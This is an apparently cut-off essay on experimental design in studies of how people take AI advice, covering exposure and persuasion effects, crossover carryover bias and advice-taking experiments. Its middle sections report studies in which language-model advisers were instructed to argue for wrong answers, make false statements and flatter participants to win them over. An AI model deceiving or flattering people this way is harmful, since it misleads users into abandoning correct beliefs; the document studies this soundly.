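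Practice items can create a first impression before the main part of a study begins. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) did this on purpose, telling participants that a model was 85% accurate and using practice items on which it had that accuracy, although it was right on only 66.5% of the test set. Researchers may do the same by accident if they pick the clearest explanations for practice to help people understand the task.

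Studies can easily overestimate how much a single glaring mistake might put people off an AI's advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received an AI's recommendations without explanations. Sometimes the AI contradicted something they felt sure about, and they barely changed their estimate. On the next task, they changed their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases. After the researchers accounted for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, this gap shrank from 11.3 points to 0.7 and was not significant. Most of the original gap probably arose because some people rarely take advice from anyone.

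### Ratings that change while the system stays the same

Ratings can drift over a study even if the system stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to estimate a system's accuracy after each of three rounds. The system was right 80% of the time in every round and never updated, although the researchers told many participants that it was learning from their feedback.

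In two of Honeycutt and colleagues' three experiments, the system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that had contributed most to its choice. Among 144 online workers, estimates of the system's accuracy rose with each round. Everyone had seen the passages in the same order, so the rise might have come from the particular passages shown later. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 94 students and rotated the order. Estimates of accuracy again rose between the first and third rounds, and so did ratings of how relevant the five words were.

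The rise in relevance ratings is less certain than the rise in perceived accuracy. Among the online workers, relevance ratings also varied by round, but no two rounds differed significantly.

What participants were told about updates doesn't seem to explain the results, since those told only that researchers would review their answers showed no detectably different trend in their estimates. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. Participants may also have learned which words were typical of each subject, or got used to the rating scale. Everyone in these two experiments saw the five words, so it is unclear whether the explanations caused the rise or whether it would have been just as large with answers alone.

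More rounds don't always lead to higher ratings. In the other experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had correctly found faces in photographs, and their estimates of its accuracy fell between the first and third rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues think that people became distrustful because the errors were so obvious. That is plausible, but a box around a face explains very little, and the experiments also differed in their images and text, participants and explanations.

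This drift matters to anyone who uses the same raters to compare versions of a system. If the raters judge the old version in March and the new one in April, their ratings may rise even if the new version is no better. Some raters need to judge the old version again in April.

### Lessons that outlast the AI

Learning from earlier explanations can change how often people agree with a model without changing their opinion of it. Suppose someone ignores the model's answers and guesses on two-option items, getting 50% right. Explanations then teach her enough to get 70% right on her own. She will now agree with the model on 70% of the items it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. If the model is right on 70% of items, her overall agreement with it rises from 50% to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate could mistake this for growing trust.

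People don't always learn much from explanations. The useful explanations in Shymanski and colleagues' study helped people choose when to claim a pension, but *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations considerably improved people's performance at image classification while the AI was helping, without notable benefits for long-term learning.

People may also learn the wrong thing from explanations. Spitzer et al. (2025) had 160 people identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six images alone, then twelve with or without help from GPT-4o, then six new ones alone. The model's answers were always right, but one group saw explanations that attributed features visible in the picture to the wrong style.

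Afterwards, people described each style in their own words, and a language model scored their descriptions. The table gives average scores as percentages. The scores before help are reconstructed from the reported gains.

| Help on the twelve images | Before help | During help | Afterwards, alone | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| Answer only | 51.7 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
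| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

Once they no longer had the AI's help, people who had read wrong explanations classified 63.3% of buildings correctly, compared with 72.5% for those who had read correct ones. This gap of about 9 points was not significant (*p* = .085), and nearly 7 points of it already existed before anyone got help. People improved by about 11 points after reading wrong explanations and by about 14 after reading correct ones. These scores don't establish that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, although *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites the experiment as showing that they did.

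The descriptions are better evidence of lasting errors. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers (*p* = .046 after correction for multiple tests). On average, they also did worse than people who had read correct explanations or had no AI, but those differences were not significant. It seems people could learn to recognise a style from the correct answers while picking up false beliefs about what defines it. Someone with such beliefs might later agree with a wrong answer because its explanation repeats the same mistake.

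"Lasting" is too strong a word here, because the whole study took about 15 minutes on average. Spitzer et al. did not test whether participants still held the false beliefs the next day.

AI help can affect how people work later, even when its explanations are sound. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 185 people had an AI's help with twelve problems and then worked alone. They solved 57% of the test problems, a smaller share than the 120 people who never had help, and gave up more often. The measured gap may be larger than the true effect, because the researchers removed people who couldn't do basic fractions, and some people in the AI group could have used the AI to pass that check.

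*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study in which people judged true and false information more accurately while a persuasive AI was helping them. But when they judged new items alone after each session, their accuracy fell from week to week.

A study of wrong explanations therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same AI answers with correct explanations or none, as in the experiment by Spitzer et al. If researchers compare people who read wrong explanations only with people who never used the AI, they can't tell whether a poor score comes from false beliefs or from lack of practice.

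## Whether repeated advice teaches people to defer

Learned deference, where people follow a system more because it has been right before, could be a large part of the exposure effect for people who use the same chatbot every day. Jones and colleagues tested for it in four experiments with preregistered hypotheses. They varied how often an adviser was right on four introductory questions, then measured how many people it persuaded on a fifth.

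### The procedure

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. The questions were hard, and students got 49% right.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the four introductory questions, a reliable advisor always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so twice and an unreliable one never did. After each conversation of up to five minutes, students answered the question again and learned the correct answer.

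The introductory questions were the two correct answers and the two incorrect answers that a student had been most confident in. Every adviser agreed with her on two of the four. The reliable adviser agreed with her correct answers and the unreliable one with her incorrect answers, so neither could win her trust just by agreeing more often.

The student had been very unsure about the last question, and the adviser always argued against her first answer. That answer was right for about half of the students, so reliable and unreliable advisers were about equally likely to be wrong on this question. Any difference in how often they persuaded students had to come from what had happened earlier.

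Jones and colleagues measured success as the share of students who ended up with the adviser's answer, compared with the 40% expected by chance. They also measured the change in students' confidence in that answer.

### With and without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never learned the correct answers. The table shows the results for the last question in each experiment. Changes in confidence are measured in points towards the adviser's answer.

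| Adviser's record | Success with feedback | Change in confidence | Success without feedback | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 48 | 90% | 46 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 30 | 88% | 43 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 19 | 89% | 45 |

With feedback, the reliable adviser did significantly better than the unreliable one on both measures. The mixed adviser's position is less certain, because it differed significantly from the reliable one only in the change in confidence and did not differ significantly from the unreliable one on either measure. Even the unreliable adviser did better than chance. Most students still followed its advice over an answer they were unsure of, although they had just learned that it was wrong four times in a row.

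Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. This could be a ceiling effect, because even the unreliable adviser persuaded 89% of people. The students in the two experiments also took part at different times and may have differed in other ways. The third experiment dealt with both problems.

### Conversation and bare recommendations

For the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to a reliable or an unreliable adviser, with or without feedback. Half of the students had conversations with the adviser, and the others saw only its recommendation on each question. This time the last question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Any student it persuaded therefore gave up a correct answer, and only about 3% would have switched by chance.

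| Feedback | Adviser's record | Conversation | Bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, a good record again made no significant difference, even though success rates were now well below the maximum. With feedback, a good record helped in conversations and for bare recommendations.

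Jones and colleagues had expected an adviser's good record to matter more in conversation, where the adviser can build rapport, but they found no sign of this in their planned test (*p* = .57). They suggest that two separate effects could explain the results, with conversation persuading people and feedback teaching them whether this adviser's answers are worth following.

The effects of a good record and of conversation were roughly additive on a logarithmic scale. The planned test compared *odds*, the number of people who switched for each person who didn't. In conversation, the odds were 67/33 = 2.03 with a good record and 21/79 = 0.27 with a bad one, so a good record multiplied them by about 7.6. For bare recommendations, it multiplied them by about 5.2. With roughly 50 people in each group, those two multipliers could easily differ by chance, and multiplying odds by the same amount is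 the same as adding the same amount to their logarithms. The effects look less additive in percentage points, because a good record raised the share of people who switched by 67 − 21 = 46 points in conversation and only 25 − 6 = 19 points for bare recommendations.

In percentage points, the interaction is 67 − 21 − 25 + 6 = 27. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 22 points, so the interaction probably isn't zero on this scale. The change in confidence, a secondary measure, showed a similar pattern. A good record added 37 points in conversation and 18 for bare recommendations, a barely significant difference (*p* = .049).

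Odds seem better for working out how the effects combine, because a success rate of 6% can hardly fall any further in percentage points. Percentage points are better for estimating harm. A good record led about 46 more people in every 100 to give up a correct answer after a conversation, and about 19 more after a bare recommendation.

The students who had conversations with the adviser were not just deferring to it. On introductory questions where it disagreed with them and they got no feedback, they adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When the adviser gave only a recommendation, the figures were 25% and 32%. Something in the conversations must have helped students tell right answers from wrong ones. But it only helped people who were already confident. Jones and colleagues estimated that, across all the experiments, AI advisers had an advantage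 of about 17 points when arguing for the truth with people who were 90% confident, and about 1 point with people who were 50% confident. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

### AI and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The human advisers also had to argue for assigned answers, whatever they believed. Everyone got feedback, and the adviser had been right on either all or half of the introductory questions. People had answered all five questions confidently.

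AI advisers with a perfect record succeeded 90% of the time on the last question, compared with 55% for those with a mixed record. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. A perfect record helped the AI advisers significantly more than the human ones (*p* = .002).

The comparison with a thermometer does not easily explain this, because a person who has been right four times has the same record as an AI that has been right four times. The difference may come from their explanations. When arguing for a right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One human adviser explained the balloon by saying that helium made it defy gravity. Someone who hears a false explanation for a right answer may reasonably conclude that the adviser was lucky.

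People's ratings fit this explanation. On a seven-point scale, they thought reliable advisers had seldom been wrong, whether human (2.8) or AI (2.4). But when asked how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, they gave reliable AI advisers 5.4 and mixed ones 4.0, while reliable human advisers got 4.3 and mixed ones 3.8. If this explanation is right, the reasons that come with earlier answers affect how much those answers lead people to defer.

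### How much deference people brought with them

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The best evidence for this comes from the bare recommendations, which give no reasons that could persuade people. On the first introductory question where they disagreed with a bare recommendation, students who got feedback followed it about 30% of the time. They had been 87% confident in their own answers, so by chance they would have followed it only about 6% of the time. By the fourth question, they followed the reliable adviser, which had a perfect record, 28% of the time and the unreliable one, which had a terrible record, 4% of the time.

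On the first question of the fourth experiment, before any adviser had a record, people deferred to the AI in 83% of disagreements and to human advisers in 50%. Older research also found that people are reluctant to take each other's advice. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them other students' estimates and let them revise their own. He paid them for accuracy, yet they moved only 27% of the way towards the advice on average.

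The 83% reflects the AI's arguments as well as any deference. In the planned comparison, the AI's success rate rose from 83% on the first question to 90% after a perfect record, which was not significant. But the 83% is a misleading baseline for judging whether trust grew, because most of the AI's answers on the first question were right, compared with half on the last. Jones and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison with the first question in the mixed group, where the AI had succeeded 74% of the time. From there, success rose by 16 points after a perfect record (*p* = .041) and fell by 19 after a mixed one. Another version of this test found a weaker rise (*p* = .098), so the gain is uncertain.

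The third experiment gives a stronger reason to think that people can learn to defer. In conversation, the reliable adviser succeeded 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it. That gain of 29 points is about as large as the unreliable adviser's loss of 27, and is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the gain may have arisen because students also learned from the feedback that two of their own confident answers had been wrong, which could make anyone readier to switch. The first two experiments could not have shown a similar gain, because success was already so high without feedback.

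Much of the deference therefore existed before the experiments, perhaps learned from months of using ChatGPT, and feedback that confirmed the adviser's answers probably added to it. Without feedback, there was little sign that repeated advice taught people to defer. In one group of the third experiment, success rose from 65% to 100% over the introductory questions, but the 100% figure is based on 18 disagreements, and success fell to 38% on the final question.

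### Noticing errors without acting on them

At the end of the second experiment, students rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things, from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often). The average rating was 3.0 for reliable advisers and 4.0 for both mixed and unreliable ones. Students had therefore noticed some difference in accuracy without any feedback, but they had followed all three kinds of adviser equally often.

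Students who later said the unreliable adviser made mistakes may have been remembering the times they rejected its arguments. On introductory questions where the adviser contradicted them, students gave in to the unreliable adviser 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the reliable one. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the second experiment, students were close to guessing, so following an adviser they doubted could also be sensible on the last question.

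The difference in ratings was not consistent across experiments. In the third experiment, students without feedback did not rate the unreliable adviser as wrong more often, though those who had talked to it did find it less persuasive and more deceptive. Even in the second experiment, students without feedback couldn't tell an adviser that was always wrong from one that was wrong half the time.

Feedback made the ratings more accurate, but behaviour still did not fully match them. In the first experiment, students rated their likelihood of following the unreliable adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had followed it on the last question. They gave this rating after seeing the correct answer to that question, so some had just learned that the adviser had misled them again.

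### Why other studies found learning without feedback

Psychologists have studied advice for decades with *judge-adviser* experiments, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final one. In some of these experiments, people learned which advisers were good without seeing the correct answers.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, concluded that advisers' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain. In their dates task, as Jones and colleagues describe it, advisers gave a year and a range, so judges had several clues to their quality. A huge range or an absurd year suggests that the adviser doesn't know the answer, while a year close to one that the judge half remembers suggests competence. An adviser choosing between two options provides much less evidence of quality, and a fluent argument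 can make an implausible answer sound reasonable.

Agreement is another clue. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had 46 people judge which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers who were right 80% or 60% of the time. Half of the participants got no feedback on their answers, but the more accurate advisers still influenced them more. If a judge is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b* and their errors are independent, then on two-option questions:

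- agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The judges were right about 71% of the time, so they would be expected to agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. People who trust whoever agrees with them will therefore tend to trust the more accurate adviser. Pescetelli and Yeung think people also give more weight to agreement when they are confident in their own answer.

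This clue disappears if the judge is right only half the time, because with *a* = 50% the agreement rate is 50% however good the adviser is. Jones and colleagues created this situation by choosing introductory questions, half of which students had answered correctly, and having every adviser agree with half of the students' answers. The students' confidence couldn't help either, because they had also been very confident in their wrong answers.

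In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), participants practised with two advisers and then chose which one to consult. Without feedback, people doing a dots task chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time, a small but significant preference, while people doing a dates task chose it 45% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. With feedback on the dates task, the figure rose to 67%.

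The table compares what people could have learned from agreement alone. The last two columns concern people who got no feedback.

| Experiment | Earlier trials per adviser | Expected agreement, better and worse adviser | Extra agreements with the better adviser | Did people favour the better adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pescetelli and Yeung, dots | 100 | 62% and 54% | 8 | Yes |
| Jaquiery and Yeung, dots | 60 | 63% and 54% | 5 | Slightly |
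| Jaquiery and Yeung, dates | 15 | 55% and 52% | About half of one | Not detectably |
| Jones and colleagues | 4 | 50% and 50% | 0 | Not detectably |

People learned in the experiments where agreement gave them something to learn from. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so agreement may not fully explain the results. Jaquiery and Yeung found no significant correlation between how often an adviser had agreed with someone and how often that person chose that adviser. People who received no feedback showed no average preference when offered a choice between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one.

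The results from Jones and colleagues therefore show only that people didn't learn from four conversations in which agreement and confidence were useless as clues. People may still be able to learn without feedback in other conditions. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about her own profession may well notice when it is unreliable, though she has much less evidence to judge it by when she asks about things she doesn't know.

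Ratings are not always more sensitive than behaviour. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. Without feedback, people's ratings of the advisers depended on agreement but not detectably on accuracy. The advisers' influence on people's answers depended on agreement and, more weakly, on accuracy (*p* = .05). This is the reverse of what Jones and colleagues found, so researchers who want to know whether people have noticed an adviser's errors should measure both ratings and influence.

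### The participants, the advisers and a missing group

In the four experiments, only students at one American university were tested without feedback. The online adults in the fourth experiment always got feedback. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and people with more at stake might question an adviser more.

The advisers were also unusual in that their instructions allowed them to lie and told them to build rapport. When arguing for a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations. An ordinary assistant that makes a mistake usually isn't trying to persuade, and it may express some doubt. The 89% success rate for an adviser that is always wrong is therefore a poor estimate of how often people accept ordinary mistakes.

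GPT-4.5 also became more likely to give up its assigned answer as a session went on. Across the experiments, AI advisers did so in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth ones. If students became more deferential while the adviser gave up more often, the two changes could have partly cancelled out. GPT-5 never gave up its assigned answer in the fourth experiment, so this problem doesn't affect its results.

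The gap between conversation and bare recommendations may not be due only to the reasons the adviser gave. In conversation, students could also ask questions, and the adviser could respond to their doubts and compliment them. When the adviser's first message included flattery, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, although Jones and colleagues did not vary flattery at random. Students were also told that a bare recommendation was "a hint from an experimental AI assistant", while those in conversations were told only that they would talk to "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have put some students off.

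The biggest gap in measuring the exposure effect is the lack of a group without earlier advice. The experiments compare good records with bad ones, and everyone received advice on four questions before the last one. The success rates of 90%, 88% and 89% without feedback could all be higher, or all lower, than they would have been with no earlier conversations. Comparing the first question with the last doesn't settle this in the first three experiments, because students were more confident about one than the other. Settling it would take another group of students whose first conversation was about the final question.

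## Choosing who sees explanations, and in what order

A study can mix the exposure effect with the persuasion effect if it shows explanations in the wrong order, even if it includes people who have seen none.

The invented table of agreement rates helps compare designs. In it, fresh raters agreed with 50% of recommendations without explanations and 60% of those with explanations, while experienced raters agreed with 62% and 72%. Explanations therefore raised agreement by 10 points (the persuasion effect), and earlier exposure to explanations raised it by 12 (the exposure effect). A good design should let researchers detect at least one of these effects.

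### Separate groups

In the simplest design, a random half of the participants see explanations and the rest see only the AI's recommendations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that slightly over 55% of them gave each person only one condition. This was less common in *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. In that review, 22.1% of studies varied conditions only between people, 22.1% only within the same person, and 47.6% did both.

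Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in what people saw before the study. But the estimates are imprecise, because some people agree with almost anything and others with almost nothing, and chance can put more of one kind in one group.

Each person stays in one condition, so nothing can carry over from one condition to the other, but explanations still accumulate in the group that gets them. On the first item, the explanation group agrees 60% of the time and the other group 50%, a gap of 10 points. By the twentieth item, people in the explanation group have already read nineteen explanations and agree 72% of the time, while the others still agree 50% of the time. The gap is now 22 points, the same wrong figure that the company got by comparing its experienced panel with newcomers.

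Researchers should show the items in random order and report the gap in agreement between recommendations with and without explanations at each position, not just the average. If the gap grows, earlier explanations may have made people more willing to agree with anything the model says, or they may have made each new explanation more persuasive. A study that shows explanations to one group and not the other can't distinguish between these two effects, because nobody who has seen explanations goes on to judge a recommendation without one.

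### The crossover and its bias

In a crossover, each person completes one block of items with explanations and one without, so differences in how generous people are cancel out.

In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) give guidance for reporting crossover trials in medicine. They consider the design most appropriate for stable conditions and for treatments with reversible, short-lived effects. It works poorly for fertility treatment, because a woman who becomes pregnant in the first period can't go on to the second. Explanations present a similar difficulty, because people can't unlearn them.

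Let τ be the persuasion effect. Let π be the *period effect*, which is any change between the first and second blocks that would have happened in either condition, for example because people got tired. Let λ be the carryover from explanations to later bare recommendations. To keep the algebra simple, suppose that each block is a single judgement and that bare recommendations have no carryover of their own. If fresh raters agree with a bare recommendation at rate μ, the agreement rates are:

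| Order | First block | Second block | Explained minus bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations second | μ | μ + τ + π | τ + π |
| Explanations first | μ + τ | μ + π + λ | τ − π − λ |

Half of the participants are in each order, so the study reports the average of the two differences.

- crossover estimate = ½[(τ + π) + (τ − π − λ)] = τ − λ/2

Using both orders, or *counterbalancing*, removes the period effect π, which raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount. It doesn't remove the carryover λ, which appears in only one of them. If the true persuasion effect τ is 10 points, λ = 12 and π = 0, the differences are 10 and −2, which average to an estimated effect of 4 points. Recruiting more people would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

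The first blocks alone give the right answer, 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points. The error comes from the second blocks, where raters seeing explanations for the first time (60%) are compared with raters who saw them earlier but no longer do (62%). *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) shows that the usual estimate from a crossover is a weighted average of the first-block and second-block comparisons, so any bias in the second comparison also biases the estimate.

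In a crossover, nobody gets the same condition twice. Comparing judgments of recommendations without explanations in the second block with those in the first gives the effect of earlier explanations plus the effect of practice (λ + π), so a researcher could wrongly attribute the effect of practice to the explanations. Separating the two effects would take a group that judges recommendations without explanations in both blocks.

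Counterbalancing would work if carryover were equally strong in both directions, because the two effects would cancel. If bare recommendations raised later agreement with explained answers by κ, the crossover estimate would be τ + (κ − λ)/2. But equal carryover is unlikely, because explanations give people reasons they can remember and bare recommendations don't. Li and colleagues describe the same imbalance in drug trials, where a drug taken first can make a later placebo look effective, but a placebo taken first probably won't affect the drug's results.

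Carryover can also make the estimate too high. People who are used to explanations may find a bare recommendation inadequate and agree with it less, which makes λ negative. Ho and Min illustrate biased crossovers with an invented opioid painkiller that causes severe withdrawal pain. Their formula implies that the drug would look better than it is, because the withdrawal pain comes during the placebo period and makes the placebo look worse. In their story, however, regulators make the opposite mistake and conclude that the drug increases pain.

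Having many items in each block can change the size and even the direction of the error. If the exposure effect sets in quickly, people will agree with about 72% of explained answers in either block, but with 50% of unexplained ones in the first block and 62% in the second. The within-person difference is then 22 points for people who see unexplained answers first and 10 for those who see them second, so the crossover estimate is 16 points instead of 4. Comparing only the first blocks gives about 22, as using separate groups would. A first-block analysis removes carryover between conditions but not the effect of earlier explanations within the same block.

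*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* found small order effects, but its experiments varied when the model made its mistakes, and every participant saw explanations throughout. The results therefore don't show that crossovers are safe.

Some researchers avoid the problem by putting any session without explanations first. *CoAX* (2026) did this in a study where people thought aloud while using explanations. Each person had two sessions of ten trials, and anyone who had a session without explanations had it first. This order removes λ, but the difference between those people's two sessions is then τ + π. If practice alone raised agreement by 5 points, a persuasion effect of 10 points would look like 15. This would be a serious problem in a study measuring the size of an effect, though it matters little in one about how people reason.

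A better version starts everyone on recommendations without explanations, then gives explanations to a random half in the second block. When that block starts, both halves have had the same practice and neither has seen an explanation before, so comparing them at that point gives the persuasion effect without π or λ. Researchers can also use how readily each person agreed in the first block to make the estimate more precise.

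### Testing for carryover before choosing the analysis

Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that using a carryover test to choose how to analyze a crossover is seriously flawed. In this two-stage procedure, which clinical-trial statisticians once recommended, the researcher uses only the first blocks if the test is significant and all the data otherwise. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, noted that the procedure was still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. Dwan and colleagues advise against testing for carryover at all.

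The test for carryover compares people's total scores between the two orders. Everyone completes one block with explanations and one without, so if there is no carryover, the totals should be the same on average in both orders. Suppose that, by chance, the people who see explanations first are unusually generous raters. Their high totals will look like carryover, and the researcher will switch to analysing only the first blocks. But their generosity also inflates the first-block difference, so she has switched to the analysis it distorts most.

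A simple case shows the size of the problem. Suppose explanations have no effect, ratings in the two blocks correlate at .5, and the researcher tests for carryover at the 10% level. The carryover test and the first-block comparison then correlate at √(1.5/2) = .87. When the carryover test is significant, the first-block comparison will also be significant about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The overall false positive rate is 0.1 × 37% + 0.9 × 5%, or about 8%.

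A non-significant result doesn't rule out carryover either. The test depends on differences between people, so it is much less sensitive than the crossover itself and can easily miss a carryover large enough to seriously bias the estimate. Ho and Min suggest treating a difference between the first-block and second-block estimates as a warning sign, but they caution that the two can differ by chance, or match because several biases cancel.

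Researchers should choose the main analysis before they see any data. If they would trust only the first blocks, they should use separate groups and spend the money on more participants.

### A crossover with 128 people

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used a crossover to test whether text written by a language model helps people with charts that explain other models' predictions. The seven charts covered subjects such as credit risk and demand for rental bikes. Half of the 128 participants saw all seven charts with the text and then all seven without it, and the other half saw them in the reverse order. After every chart, they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they understood the model and trusted its prediction.

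The text raised understanding ratings by 0.352 points and trust ratings by 0.256. Truss and colleagues had also planned a first-block analysis, which lets us see what happened in each block. The second-block averages below are reconstructed from the reported differences.

| Average rating | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, chart only | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Understanding, chart and text | 3.91 | 4.02 |
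| Trust, chart only | 3.83 | 3.70 |
| Trust, chart and text | 3.92 | 4.11 |

People who saw the text second rated their understanding 0.455 points higher with it than without it, while the difference was 0.247 for people who saw it first. Truss and colleagues suggest that people who had first tried to read the charts alone gained more from the text. But the averages fit a simpler explanation, because ratings were about 0.1 points higher in the second block than in the first, both with and without the text. If the text added 0.351 points and being in the second block added 0.104, the differences would be 0.351 + 0.104 = 0.455 and 0.351 − 0.104 = 0.247, as observed. Perhaps people felt more confident when they saw the same charts again.

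A period effect doesn't bias a crossover, and the first-block estimate for understanding was 0.349, almost the same as the overall estimate. Ratings fell from 3.91 to 3.66 once the explanations disappeared, which is more surprising because participants had read an explanation of each chart only minutes earlier. Either they hadn't retained much of it, or their ratings depended heavily on what was on the page.

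The results for trust are less consistent. The text raised trust by only 0.095 points in the first block (*p* = .40), but by about 0.4 in the second. Truss and colleagues attribute the loss of significance in the first block to "lower precision, not a changed point estimate". The first-block analysis is less precise, with a standard error of 0.112 compared with 0.036 for the main analysis. But the estimate also fell by almost two thirds, from 0.256 in the main analysis to 0.095. An estimate of 0.256 would have been significant even with the larger standard error (0.256 ÷ 0.112 = 2.29, *p* ≈ .02), so the fall in the estimate is part of the reason the result lost significance.

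The 95% interval for the first blocks runs from −0.126 to 0.315, which includes both zero and 0.256, so this result doesn't show that the text failed to raise trust. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that if carryover were equal in both directions, the overall and first-block estimates would differ this much about 9% of the time.

Another result suggests that the whole sample's low first-block estimate was due to chance. Among the 75 people who passed every attention check, the first-block estimate was 0.281 (*p* = .055), almost the same as their overall estimate of 0.278. For the whole sample to average 0.095, the other 53 people must have had a first-block effect of about −0.17. But most of those 53 had failed a question about whether 2010 came after 1990, and people who failed that question had nearly the same overall trust effect as those who passed it (0.246 and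 0.259). A few harsh raters who happened to see the text first may therefore have lowered the first-block estimate.

If the difference is real, it probably comes from people comparing the two versions. Someone who has seen a chart with text may then trust a chart without text less, and can also guess what the researchers expect. People in the first block had seen only one version. Truss and colleagues accept that their evidence on trust comes from comparing the same person's responses to both versions, and that the comparison between people doesn't independently confirm it.

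### Randomising each item

Researchers can also decide at random, for each item, whether a person sees an explanation. After the first few items, everyone has seen some explanations, and what people saw before an explained item is similar, on average, to what they saw before an unexplained one. The difference between the two kinds of item is then 72 − 62 = 10 points. Tiredness and practice affect both kinds equally, and each person still serves as her own control.

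This design measures the persuasion effect on people who already have some experience, which can differ from the effect on fresh raters.

When a study randomises whether each item has an explanation, every participant soon sees one, so the study can't measure the full effect of earlier explanations. It can detect a short-lived part of that effect. Whether a recommendation without an explanation follows an explained item or an unexplained one is random, so a difference in agreement between the two cases would show the effect of a single recent explanation, but not the effect of having read twenty explanations rather than none.

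People who switch between answers with and without explanations also notice when an explanation is missing. They may distrust a bare recommendation because the previous answer came with reasons, which would make explanations look more persuasive than they are when people see only one format.

### Randomising earlier exposure as well

To estimate the exposure effect, researchers have to randomise both what people see earlier and what they see now. A random half of the participants first judges twenty items with explanations, while the other half judges the same items with recommendations alone. The researchers then randomise everyone again, so that half of each group judges new items with explanations and half judges them without.

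These four groups correspond to the four cells of the table. The exposure effect is 62 − 50 = 12 points. Everyone in this comparison has already judged twenty items, so practice and tiredness cancel out. Among people who saw no earlier explanations, the persuasion effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points. We can also calculate the interaction from the four cells.

Ho and Min call this *sequential randomisation*. In a crossover, a person's first condition determines her second, so a statistical model can't estimate separate effects for the two. Randomising again makes the second condition independent of the first. It also prevents changes during the first stage, such as in people's mood or interest in the task, from being more common in one of the final conditions.

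The final test needs to be short for people who get explanations in it, because those who had never seen one will have seen one after the first item. The cleanest option is to give each person one explained item, drawn at random from a large set so that the result doesn't depend on a single claim. People who get recommendations without explanations can judge more items, though the effect of the earlier explanations may fade as they go.

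The table shows what each design would find with the invented agreement rates. For designs with many items, it assumes that the exposure effect has reached full strength.

| Design | Comparison | Persuasion effect reported | Exposure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, first item | 60 − 50 | 10 | Not available |
| Separate groups, later items | 72 − 50 | 22 | Not available |
| Crossover, one item per block | Average of 60 − 50 and 60 − 62 | 4 | Not available |
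| Crossover, long blocks | Average of 72 − 50 and 72 − 62 | 16 | Not available |
| Each item randomised, later items | 72 − 62 | 10 | Not available |
| Earlier and current explanations both randomised | All four rates | 10 | 12 |

The main drawback of the full factorial is that it takes many people and a long first stage to produce a few useful judgements. People may also quit. If reading twenty explanations drives away those who dislike them, the remaining experienced raters will be unusually keen on explanations, and the study will overestimate the exposure effect. Ho and Min describe a similar problem in a hypothetical cancer trial, where the sickest patients in the control group die before the second period, leaving a healthier group. Researchers should report how many people left each group and at what stage.

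A company that only wants to know whether explanations persuade its regular users doesn't need all four groups. It could take people who already use the system and randomise whether each item they see comes with an explanation. The four-group factorial design is worth the extra work when the company wants to know how earlier explanations affected those users.

### Breaks between conditions

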